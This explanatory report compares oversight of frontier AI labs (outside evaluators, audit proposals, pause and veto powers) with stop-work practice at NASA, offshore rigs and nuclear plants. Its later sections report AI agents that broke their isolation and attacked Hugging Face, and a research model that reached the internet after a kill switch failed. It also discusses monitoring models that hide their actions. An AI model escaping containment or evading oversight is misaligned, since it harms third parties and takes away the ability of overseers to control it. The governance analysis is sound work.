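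The public learned of this on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date in question. A disagreement like this would have delayed a SUBSAFE certification, but METR published its disagreement after Anthropic had made its decisions.

Google DeepMind has also allowed an outside audit. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried it out, and its founder, Miles Brundage, said AVERI took no compensation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts credits for using models from several of the companies, including Google DeepMind.

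The main arrangements compare as follows.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Access | Publication | Power over the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | The developer | The widest | The developer decides | Advice to managers |
| Government institutes | Taxpayers | Whatever developers agree to share | Some results | Advice |
| METR's test of Mythos 5.1 | METR worked unpaid | Ten business days, plus Anthropic's answers | Anthropic could edit the text | Advice |
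| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce works unpaid, and OpenAI covers computing | Six weeks, a few models, selected records | Report with redactions, nothing on internal-only models | Advice, with a full report to a board committee |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | Employee-like | Main conclusions, with much evidence redacted | Advice |

Refusing a fee removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator still needs access to do its work, and the company can end that access or decline to renew it. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows that an evaluator in this position can still disagree in public, but not how many criticisms evaluators soften or leave out. Somebody else, usually donors, also has to fund work done without a fee, which limits how many companies a nonprofit can examine.

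### What the law asks for

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer must describe in the framework its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and must state in its reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that hardly involved them can still comply by disclosing that. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also centres on published safety protocols and incident reports rather than compulsory audits.

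The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has stricter requirements. Companies can choose to sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Fortune (2026), developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" have to give external evaluators free access for testing. Under the Code, signatories should also have qualified independent evaluators test such a model before release, unless it is similar to one already judged safe or they searched early and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become important if evaluators remain scarce.

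OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy both the Californian law and the European Code. The framework says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators, to help assess risks or judge its safeguards. It also says external experts will inform the written justification for accepting a risk "as available and appropriate".

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, contrasts this with the company's older Preparedness Framework, which provides for third parties to evaluate models and stress-test safeguards. OpenAI can answer that the older framework remains in effect and that the two documents together describe its practices. The difference still has legal consequences. OpenAI risks a penalty under SB 53 if it breaks a promise in the newer document, which it has designated as its framework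 under the act, but its firmer commitment to outside testing is in the older one.

In practice, OpenAI now does more than the word "may" requires. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "protect against blind spots", and four organisations now have agreements to look for them. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company can shrink or end a voluntary programme when a release is late and the pressure is greatest.

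### Proposals for graded audits

Brundage and more than 30 other researchers and governance experts published *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) alongside AVERI's launch. The paper describes what a fuller system might look like. Auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information" would check a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its systems and practices with agreed standards. The paper argues that it is not enough for developers to publish more, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

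It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the fourth, they continuously verify the developer's claims, using methods that should work even if the developer tries to deceive them. The Decoder reports that the first level roughly matches practice in early 2026, when testing was limited and access restricted, while the fourth would offer "treaty-grade" assurance. A government might want that level of assurance before relying on a rival country's promise about that country's AI companies.

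AVERI's scale puts more weight than IEC 61508 on access, duration and resistance to deception. This suits AI companies better, because outside assessors' lack of information is a bigger problem there than a lack of separate management. OpenAI's November pilots last weeks or months and cover what OpenAI agrees to show, so they seem closer to the bottom of the scale than the top.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also borrows from auditing in other high-stakes industries. Assessors would try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims. Apollo warns that this may achieve little if assessors have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A scale of audit quality addresses access and resources but not influence, because a company could still ignore the findings of even a continuous audit.

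In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a think tank trying to work out how to make third-party auditing effective and universal. It is not yet an audit profession. According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, partly from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage regards these donors as people who know the industry's problems and want more accountability. That may well be true, but an auditor whose donors work for the companies it audits should expect questions about its independence, even if it refuses money from their executives.

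MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits on a larger scale. If every developer paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors, a company could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. The companies as a group could still press for weak standards, so it would matter a great deal who controlled the fund.

### The developers' case for limiting access

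Companies have serious reasons to restrict what outsiders see. Anthropic says some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors, and that other details, such as how it trains models and how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Each additional person with access is someone else a spy could bribe or a hacker could impersonate. An evaluator that works inside two rival companies, as METR now does, also brings knowledge of each into the other.

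Anthropic said its redactions from METR's October assessment were aimed at confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is partly a safety argument, since a leaked research method could help a less careful company catch up. But a company would also want to withhold such information for commercial reasons, and a reader cannot tell which motive lies behind a particular redaction. METR could at least read the redacted material and report that it had been removed.

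These arguments support restricting what assessors publish more than restricting what they see. An assessor can read a training log on a company laptop, in a company building, and be legally barred from repeating it. OpenAI's protocols already include a secure on-site environment. MINT Research describes a related argument, made by Carly Tryens on AVERI's site, for secure enclaves, which let auditors work with confidential material under technical controls. OpenAI could let assessors search its Slack messages in such a setting. It might have other reasons to refuse, such as employees' privacy or the risk of lawsuits, but the danger of theft does not explain why approved assessors cannot read messages there.

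The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. Evaluators have to understand large training runs and know how tests of AI systems go wrong. They gain little from access to all of a developer's logs if they don't know which ones to ask for. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Developers compete to hire people with this expertise. METR is working inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its Anthropic team has six people.

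Because evaluators are scarce, having several of them also offers less protection than it seems to. If the same few organisations check every developer with similar methods, they could all miss the same type of failure at every company, which safety engineers would call a common-cause failure.

### Can AI models do the reviewing?

Language models could help make up for the shortage of human experts, because they can read far more documents than any team and have no salaries to lose. But a company that uses one of its models to check another controls both, and the two may miss the same problems. Using another company's model may not help enough, since many of the AI-written programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment shared one error.

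Models also have trouble judging safety research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) had models choose between AI safety proposals in 92 pairs and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans. In a November rerun by Sarah Wang, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models of its time, scored below chance.

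With only 92 pairs, 19 times out of 20 someone who flipped a coin for each would score between about 40 and 60 percent. The best model's result is therefore at the edge of what luck could produce, and a score slightly below chance may just reflect guessing. The experts' labels are opinions about which proposal is better and may also be wrong. Even so, the results give no reason to think that improvements in general ability have made models good at this kind of judgement.

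Combining the judgments of several weak reviewers would help if their mistakes were independent. A majority vote of thirteen models that were each right 60 percent of the time would then be correct about 77 percent of the time, the same as the estimate for humans. If all thirteen shared the same misconceptions, the vote would be right only 60 percent of the time. If each model were right half the time, as the November scores suggest, voting would add nothing even if their mistakes were independent.

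Models are more useful for searching transcripts than for judging them. Transluce's assessors have access to more transcripts than they could easily read in six weeks, and a model could pick out those in which another model appears to hide what it is doing. A person can then read each one and decide whether the model was right to flag it. The danger is that the searching model will miss some. Assessors could estimate how many it misses by planting known examples of deception, but they would have to think of the right kinds.

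## When can engineers stop work in established industries, and do they?

The outside evaluators now working inside AI companies can only advise. In older industries, some people can also stop the work, in four main ways. Any worker may halt a task, an operator may shut down a plant, a technical authority may refuse an exception to a requirement, and an engineer or manager may withhold a signature that the work needs to proceed.

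### From a cord to a signature

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord, and a team leader comes to help. If they fix it before the car leaves that work station, the team leader cancels the call and the line keeps moving. Otherwise the line stops until they have dealt with the problem. Most pulls therefore cause little delay, so a worker can pull the cord without being sure that anything is wrong. Toyota uses the cord mainly to catch defects, but the same design would also suit safety problems.

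Offshore drilling has a stricter version. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Later that year, American regulators required offshore companies to run safety management programmes. BSEE, the US offshore safety regulator, strengthened the requirement with its rule *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013). Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II* lists stop-work authority among the additions.

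Under the current rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, companies must let everyone on a facility stop work "without fear of reprisal" when they see a condition that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious injury or significant environmental harm. Anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person with "ultimate work authority", not the worker who stopped the work, decides when it resumes. The company must make sure that everyone knows who this person is at all times, even when several rigs are working together. The bar for stopping work is higher than at Toyota, because the worker needs a reason to expect serious harm.

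Licensed control room operators at American nuclear power stations may shut down the reactor without asking a manager if they judge that its safety is in jeopardy. An automatic system normally shuts it down first when a reading passes its limit, so the decision seldom depends on whether anyone is willing to lose a day's electricity sales.

All these people have to act to stop something, but a technical authority or a signatory can stop a project by doing nothing, because the project needs their approval to continue. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme works this way. The Space Shuttle programme did too, at least in theory. Before each launch, NASA's contractors had to certify in writing that their parts were ready to fly.

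| Power | Who holds it | What triggers it | Who may restart | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a task (Toyota) | Any worker on the line | A problem the worker notices | The team leader, once it is fixed | Toyota, in lost production |
| Stop a task (offshore) | Everyone on the facility | A condition likely to cause serious harm | The person with ultimate work authority | The operating company and its contractors |
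| Shut down a plant | Licensed reactor operators | A judgement that safety is in jeopardy | Plant management, with a senior licensed operator present | The plant's owner, in lost sales |
| Refuse an exception | A technical authority outside the project | A request to depart from a requirement | The authority, if the project complies or makes a better case | The project, in delay or redesign |
| Withhold a signature | Whoever certifies the work | Doubt that the work is ready | The same person, by signing | The contractor and its customer |

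### Why workers hold back

*Power and Voice at Work* (2021), a report by NELP and the Worker Institute at Cornell, describes a survey in which 47 percent of working New Yorkers said that possible retaliation could prevent them from refusing unsafe work, compared with 37 percent in the rest of the country. NELP campaigns for workers' rights, the New York sample was small, and the survey covered all kinds of jobs, not just engineering. It also measured what people expected to do, which may differ from what they would do in real danger.

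*Stop-work authority*, an article in the trade magazine *Safety+Health*, mentions another survey in which many employees feared retaliation for stopping work. It adds that new recruits may feel too uncomfortable to speak up, and recommends that employers investigate every stop and thank the person who called it.

A count of stops would be hard to interpret, because a rig where nobody stops work may be very safe or may have a crew that is afraid to stop. Offshore companies must record each decision to resume work, so they could compare those records with the hazards that inspectors find on the same rigs. A rig with many hazards and few stops would need attention.

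An organisation's description of its stop-work policy is weak evidence that employees can stop work in practice. After the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. The board concluded that this "did not reflect reality" and that managers sometimes disregarded employees' safety "time outs". Investigators of the Challenger and Columbia accidents interviewed the people involved and read their messages, so there is an unusually full record of why engineers failed to prevent the accidents.

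### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, learned that the launch site would be well below freezing overnight. Cold stiffens the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between each booster's segments, and the engineers feared that the rings would seal too slowly at ignition. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

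The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening's teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, advised NASA not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked for a recommendation from Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol executive who signed the company's flight-readiness documents. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning but would not recommend launching over the contractor's objection.

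Up to this point the signature had worked as a veto. Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk with colleagues off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Kilminster signed a recommendation to launch and faxed it to NASA. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

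The engineers who understood the seals could argue against launching, but the decision to sign belonged to an executive whose company depended on NASA's business. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Mulloy denied that NASA had told Thiokol to reconsider. Even if he was right, Thiokol's managers had just heard NASA reject the company's reasoning and complain that a 53-degree limit might delay the launch until April.

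NASA had already placed a formal constraint on further launches in July 1985, after finding that a seal had failed on an earlier flight. Mulloy had the power both to impose the constraint and to waive it, and he waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the waivers or that Thiokol's engineers had objected. Gene Thomas, the launch director, testified that with that information "we wouldn't have launched". That is easy to say after an accident, but Thomas did not have the information when he was deciding whether to launch.

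Another objection was misunderstood on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the Shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad might strike it. One of its vice presidents told NASA that "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". The president of Rockwell's Space Transportation Systems Division thought the company had made clear that it was unsafe to launch. A NASA engineering director took the statement as a reservation, and said it did not sound like Rockwell's usual "no-go". The ice played no part in the accident, and the commission agreed that Rockwell had been ambiguous. NASA could have avoided the confusion by asking each contractor to answer only "go" or "no-go".

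### Columbia's missing pictures

The space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003. About 80 seconds later, a large piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers who saw the film the next day could not tell how badly the foam had damaged the wing, and wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. According to a NASA case study for its own staff (2013), procedures for requesting such pictures had long existed, but the agency had rarely used them.

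Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, a reprint of the board's account, describes three separate requests for images. On 22 January, after two managers had contacted the military, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked several senior people whether they had a "requirement" for images. None did, but Ham did not ask the engineers analysing the damage. NASA cancelled the request to the military within 90 minutes of making it.

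The engineers then learned that they would get pictures only if they could show a "mandatory need". They could not, because they needed the pictures to find out how serious the damage was. Their computer model was little help because its makers had calibrated it on pieces of debris about 400 times smaller than the one that hit Columbia.

Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-led the damage team with a contractor's manager, wrote an email that called the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the posters around NASA that read "If it's not safe, say so". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, and later said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. NASA's most senior safety official also heard about the possible request for images and left the decision to the Shuttle's managers.

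Ham's concern that turning the Shuttle towards the cameras would interrupt scientific experiments also influenced the decision, although this would have been far less disruptive than cancelling a launch. She also believed that NASA could do nothing about any damage it found. The board observed that managers had come to believe this without studying the question. Pictures might not have saved the crew, but without them nobody had a strong reason to plan a repair or a rescue. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

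### Who has to prove what?

Before Challenger, Thiokol's engineers were used to defending their claim that a booster was ready to fly, but on the night of the teleconference they were trying to prove that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Columbia's engineers were in the same position, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had "inverted this burden of proof".

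The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in 1986. The worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring had occurred on the coldest flight, at 53°F, but another flight had leaked at 75°F. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not. With evidence like this, a launch is delayed only if the manager has to prove it is safe, rather than the objector having to prove it is dangerous.

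Mulloy's case sounded reasonable but rested on weak evidence. The Shuttle had flown successfully 24 times under the existing launch criteria, and Thiokol was proposing a new criterion on the eve of a launch. By the 3/n rule, however, 24 flights without a disaster are compatible with a failure rate as high as one in eight. Those flights were even weaker evidence about the seals, because none had been as cold as this one would be.

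Losing the Shuttle and its crew would also have been far worse than postponing the launch until a warmer day. If it was 1,000 times as bad, for example, postponing was the better choice if the cold added more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. Nobody in the teleconference could show that the added risk was smaller than that.

Managers can fairly object that no launch is ever proved safe, and that engineers can always think of something untested. If every doubt stopped a launch, the Shuttle would never have flown. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, suggested judging a launch by the temperatures the booster was qualified for, which he understood to be 40 to 90°F. He could see why NASA questioned a limit of 53 degrees, but not how it could accept a launch below 40. Mulloy replied that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant,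 which stayed warm inside the booster, and not to the seals.

McDonald's approach divides the burden of proof reasonably. Someone who wants to stop should give a specific reason when conditions are within the range engineers have tested, and someone who wants to proceed should have to produce new evidence when they are outside it. Under this rule, NASA would have postponed Challenger's launch, and it would have obtained the pictures of Columbia because the foam was far outside the damage model's range. But as Mulloy's reply shows, somebody has to decide what the tested range is, and a project manager with a launch date to meet has an incentive to interpret it broadly.

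### An authority outside the project

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wanted to take such decisions away from project managers. It recommended an independent technical engineering authority that would be responsible for the Shuttle's technical requirements and the only body that could waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies, run the hazard analyses and independently verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board required a detailed plan for the authority before the Shuttle flew again, and annual reports to Congress on how NASA was carrying it out.

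The number of existing waivers suggests why. NASA kept a list of 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, or about three-quarters. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review. Some waivers are unavoidable because engineers cannot redesign or back up every part, but the managers who granted waivers were also responsible for keeping the Shuttle on schedule.

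In 2002, an earlier task force had proposed a simpler remedy, in which an independent safety office would hold one of "three keys" to each launch, and NASA and its main contractor would hold the others. The board did not think this a perfect solution. A safety office with a key can refuse to approve a launch on the day, but an authority that owns the requirements can intervene years earlier, when changes cost less.

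After the accident, NASA created its Independent Technical Authority, which gave senior engineers called technical warrant holders the power to make decisions in their own specialities. Their managers and budgets were separate from those of the projects, to protect them from project pressure. The warrant holders relied on "trusted agents", engineers who also worked on the projects, for information.

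Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, analysed this new organisation much as an engineer would analyse a machine. They used an early form of STPA, the method from the hospital example, and found 250 risks of four general kinds:

- The authority approves something unsafe.
- It forbids something safe, which costs it support.
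- It takes too long to decide.
- It decides well, but its decisions have too little effect on the design or operation of the Shuttle.

They then built a computer simulation of how safety work, launch pressure and complacency affect one another, and ran it 200 times with different assumptions about the authority's resources and support. In more than 75 percent of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time. In the rest, it gained influence quickly and then collapsed. As accidents became frequent, its overworked staff issued many waivers to keep the Shuttle flying.

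The 75 percent is a share of simulated runs and should not be read as NASA's chance of success. The researchers built the model from documents, interviews and Leveson's long experience of the agency, and different assumptions would have produced a different share. The analysis is more useful for the weaknesses it identified. The warrant holders had independent budgets, but they depended on information from trusted agents who lacked that protection and still answered to the projects. The simulation also suggested that a rising number of waivers is a poor early warning, because it becomes noticeable only once risk is climbing. A growing backlog of investigations was an earlier sign, and a fall in the quality of engineers who wanted to join the authority might be another.

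By 2007 NASA had replaced the warrant system with one that divided technical authority among engineering, safety and medical officials. Many of them worked at its field centres, and NASA kept their funding separate from the projects'. Engineers also gained a formal way to take a disagreement to higher management. The change brought the authority closer to the daily work, which should help these officials get information, but it also put them among the people they might have to refuse.

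The Shuttle's later record is too short to show whether either arrangement worked. The Shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe missions in a row was about two in three.

### When stopping is dangerous

A train is usually safest when stopped, so engineers design its brakes to come on automatically if the control system fails. One exception is a train on fire in a tunnel, where it may be safer to continue to open air. An airliner's pilot can shut down one burning engine because the aircraft can fly on the other, but shutting down both would leave the aircraft gliding, with only one chance to land.

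Some systems stay dangerous after they stop. Immediately after a reactor shuts down, radioactive decay in its fuel still produces 6 or 7 percent of its full heat. In a reactor that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, that leaves about 200 megawatts for pumped coolant to remove. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted down after the tsunami cut off the power for cooling. An operator who shuts down a reactor therefore also needs a working cooling system and people to run it.

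Stopping work on a well can cause similar problems, because a crew that leaves the job half-finished may allow oil and gas to escape. The rule in the eCFR lets anyone halt work, but the person in charge of the job must make sure that it stops "in an orderly and safe manner".

Challenger was in a safe state the night before its launch. NASA could have drained the fuel and waited for warmer weather, and it had already postponed the launch once that day because of crosswinds. Columbia's engineers had no such option by the time they saw the film of its launch. The Shuttle could not stay in orbit indefinitely, and it could only return through the atmosphere with a damaged wing. The best opportunity to stop had come the previous autumn, when foam struck a booster during another Shuttle's launch. At the review before the next flight, managers repeated their earlier assessments of foam loss and approved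 the launch.

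## Who can stop a training run or a release at an AI company?

OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the work that led to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. In May, a team noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not understand how serious this was. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced the activity to the agents. They decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, according to Not For Private Gain, and the attack came that weekend.

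OpenAI also took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI confirmed this to Hugging Face roughly ten days after the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own and disclosed it without knowing who was behind it. In its August technical report, OpenAI accepted that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

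Nothing in these accounts suggests that the responders lacked the power to stop the evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required", so it continued. The test was supposed to keep the agents apart, so once they were exchanging messages, it was outside the conditions it was designed for. Under the approach that Allan McDonald suggested the night before Challenger's launch, anyone who wanted to continue would then have needed new evidence that it was safe.

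That is much easier to say now than on 27 June. On-call staff presumably see many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and one OpenAI employee admitted afterwards that "related incidents have been happening for a while". The responders may have been reassured because they had seen similar incidents before, much as the Shuttle's managers had been reassured by earlier foam strikes.

No regulator could overrule them, partly because the law applies more to models on the market than to unreleased ones. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, that duty begins when a company places a model on the market, and the main model in this attack was an internal one OpenAI had never released. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework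 also deals mainly with released models and covers internal ones only "in some cases", when the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

### Three halts in six weeks

OpenAI stopped work more readily after the attack. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, citing the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber capability in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework provides for OpenAI to stop developing a model further once it assesses the model as critical.

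OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain complains that the company designated Astra as critical before it had written down which safeguards a critical model needs, and was improvising them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting all of its safety rules at the time. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, most of those rules dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

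The rulebook probably did need rewriting, because it was written before anyone had seen these dangers, and tighter isolation and monitoring are useful even if the company writes them down late. But a company is not bound very tightly by restart conditions that it can rewrite during the pause. In the Navy's SUBSAFE programme, a manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs the consent of a technical authority with no stake in the schedule.

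The next halt came on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after an internal research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". Its later statement *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the end of the pause to 1 October. The stop came late because the existing kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

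Those 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop, and in the summer reaching that decision took by far the longest. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that about two months passed between the first signs engineers saw in May and the audit that recognised what those signs meant. They argue that companies should record this interval for every serious incident.

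On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's in London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, of Oxford, thought such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. OpenAI deserves credit for the delay, but outsiders know about it only from the company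 and the press. They cannot tell how many similar concerns its managers dismissed.

### A written objection and several vetoes

On the same day, OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases for training. They apply to frontier reinforcement learning. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in detail:

1. Before a run starts or continues, the training team writes a safety case. It covers how the team will avoid rewarding bad behaviour, how it will contain the model and how it will monitor it.
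2. Someone outside the team that wrote the case writes a dissenting report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time during the run, the run pauses automatically.

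If a problem comes to light that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security weakness, the company has to begin pausing every affected run. A senior leader is directly responsible for the safety case and the response to incidents, and their performance review takes this into account. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

Under these guidelines, the team that wants to train a model has to make its case first. Before Challenger's launch, by contrast, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching was dangerous. A researcher with a doubt can ask the training team to answer it in writing, and the run cannot go ahead if even one reviewer is unconvinced.

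Assigning someone to write the dissenting report also lowers the personal risk of objecting. Rodney Rocha, who never sent his email, would have had to volunteer an objection that his superiors did not want. But an assigned objection can become routine, with the writer raising a few respectable points and everyone expecting the run to proceed. OpenAI could check for this by counting how often a dissenting report changes a training plan. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that change after a challenge more informative than the number of stops.

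OpenAI's vetoes resemble SUBSAFE's, but in the Navy the manager responsible for cost and schedule shares veto power with two offices that are responsible for neither. At OpenAI, the research head and the chief scientist are also responsible for making models more capable. The head of safety has the job closest to a technical authority's, but all the reviewers belong to the same management. If they all face the same deadline, their three vetoes offer less protection than they seem to.

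An automatic pause doesn't depend on anyone's courage, and nuclear reactors have relied on similar mechanisms for decades. But it would not have stopped the evaluation on 27 June, because somebody answered the alert and decided that the work could go on. An earlier rule, from August, comes closer to covering this case. It tells staff to pause an activity if they cannot clear an alert within 30 minutes. Whether it would have stopped the evaluation depends largely on what "clear" means. The responders in June had traced the alert to its source, and might well have thought that was enough to clear it. If they had needed to show that the activity was harmless, they would have had to stop.

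### The committee that can hold back a release

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, ranks above the executives. It can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this power when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. They also secured a rule that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

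The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than a written policy because it is sworn testimony about actual decisions. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

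Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring, doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members serve on the board part-time, and by September 2026 there was no public sign that they had their own staff to help oversee the company. The nonprofit had hired people to give away its money but had not appointed a chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit at the same trial as a "grantmaking organization" and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

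The campaign's other complaint is about the overlap between the nonprofit's board and the company's. In September, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreements with the attorneys general require a second nonprofit-only director by late October, and OpenAI had not yet named one. The two directors it added in July joined both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

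The committee is supposed to disagree with the company when necessary, but most of its members also sit on the company's board. These shared directors may be better informed, and they won't necessarily favour the company. The rule about considering only the mission is meant to prevent that. The agreements also require the company to supply the nonprofit's staff and resources, much as NASA's projects paid for the safety offices that oversaw them.

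It's also unclear how far the committee's power extends. The agreements give it the right to approve the company's actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which actions it thinks this covers. It might cover training runs, or only releases. The distinction matters because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the warning signs in May and June.

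Part-time directors usually hear of such signs only if somebody in the company passes them on, and the company may have fewer people whose main job is to do that. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

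In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its written pause policy by dropping its unilateral commitments, which would have required it to pause even if its rivals carried on. The Next Web reported that the Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

In August, Anthropic said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Four days later, OpenAI announced a pause. Axios called this "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. The two companies could both be right if Anthropic had better safeguards, but outsiders could not easily check whether it did.

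On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first phase of training, for its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. If that is right, it is the clearest case so far of a frontier developer delaying work because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident. OpenAI's pauses in August and September both followed incidents.

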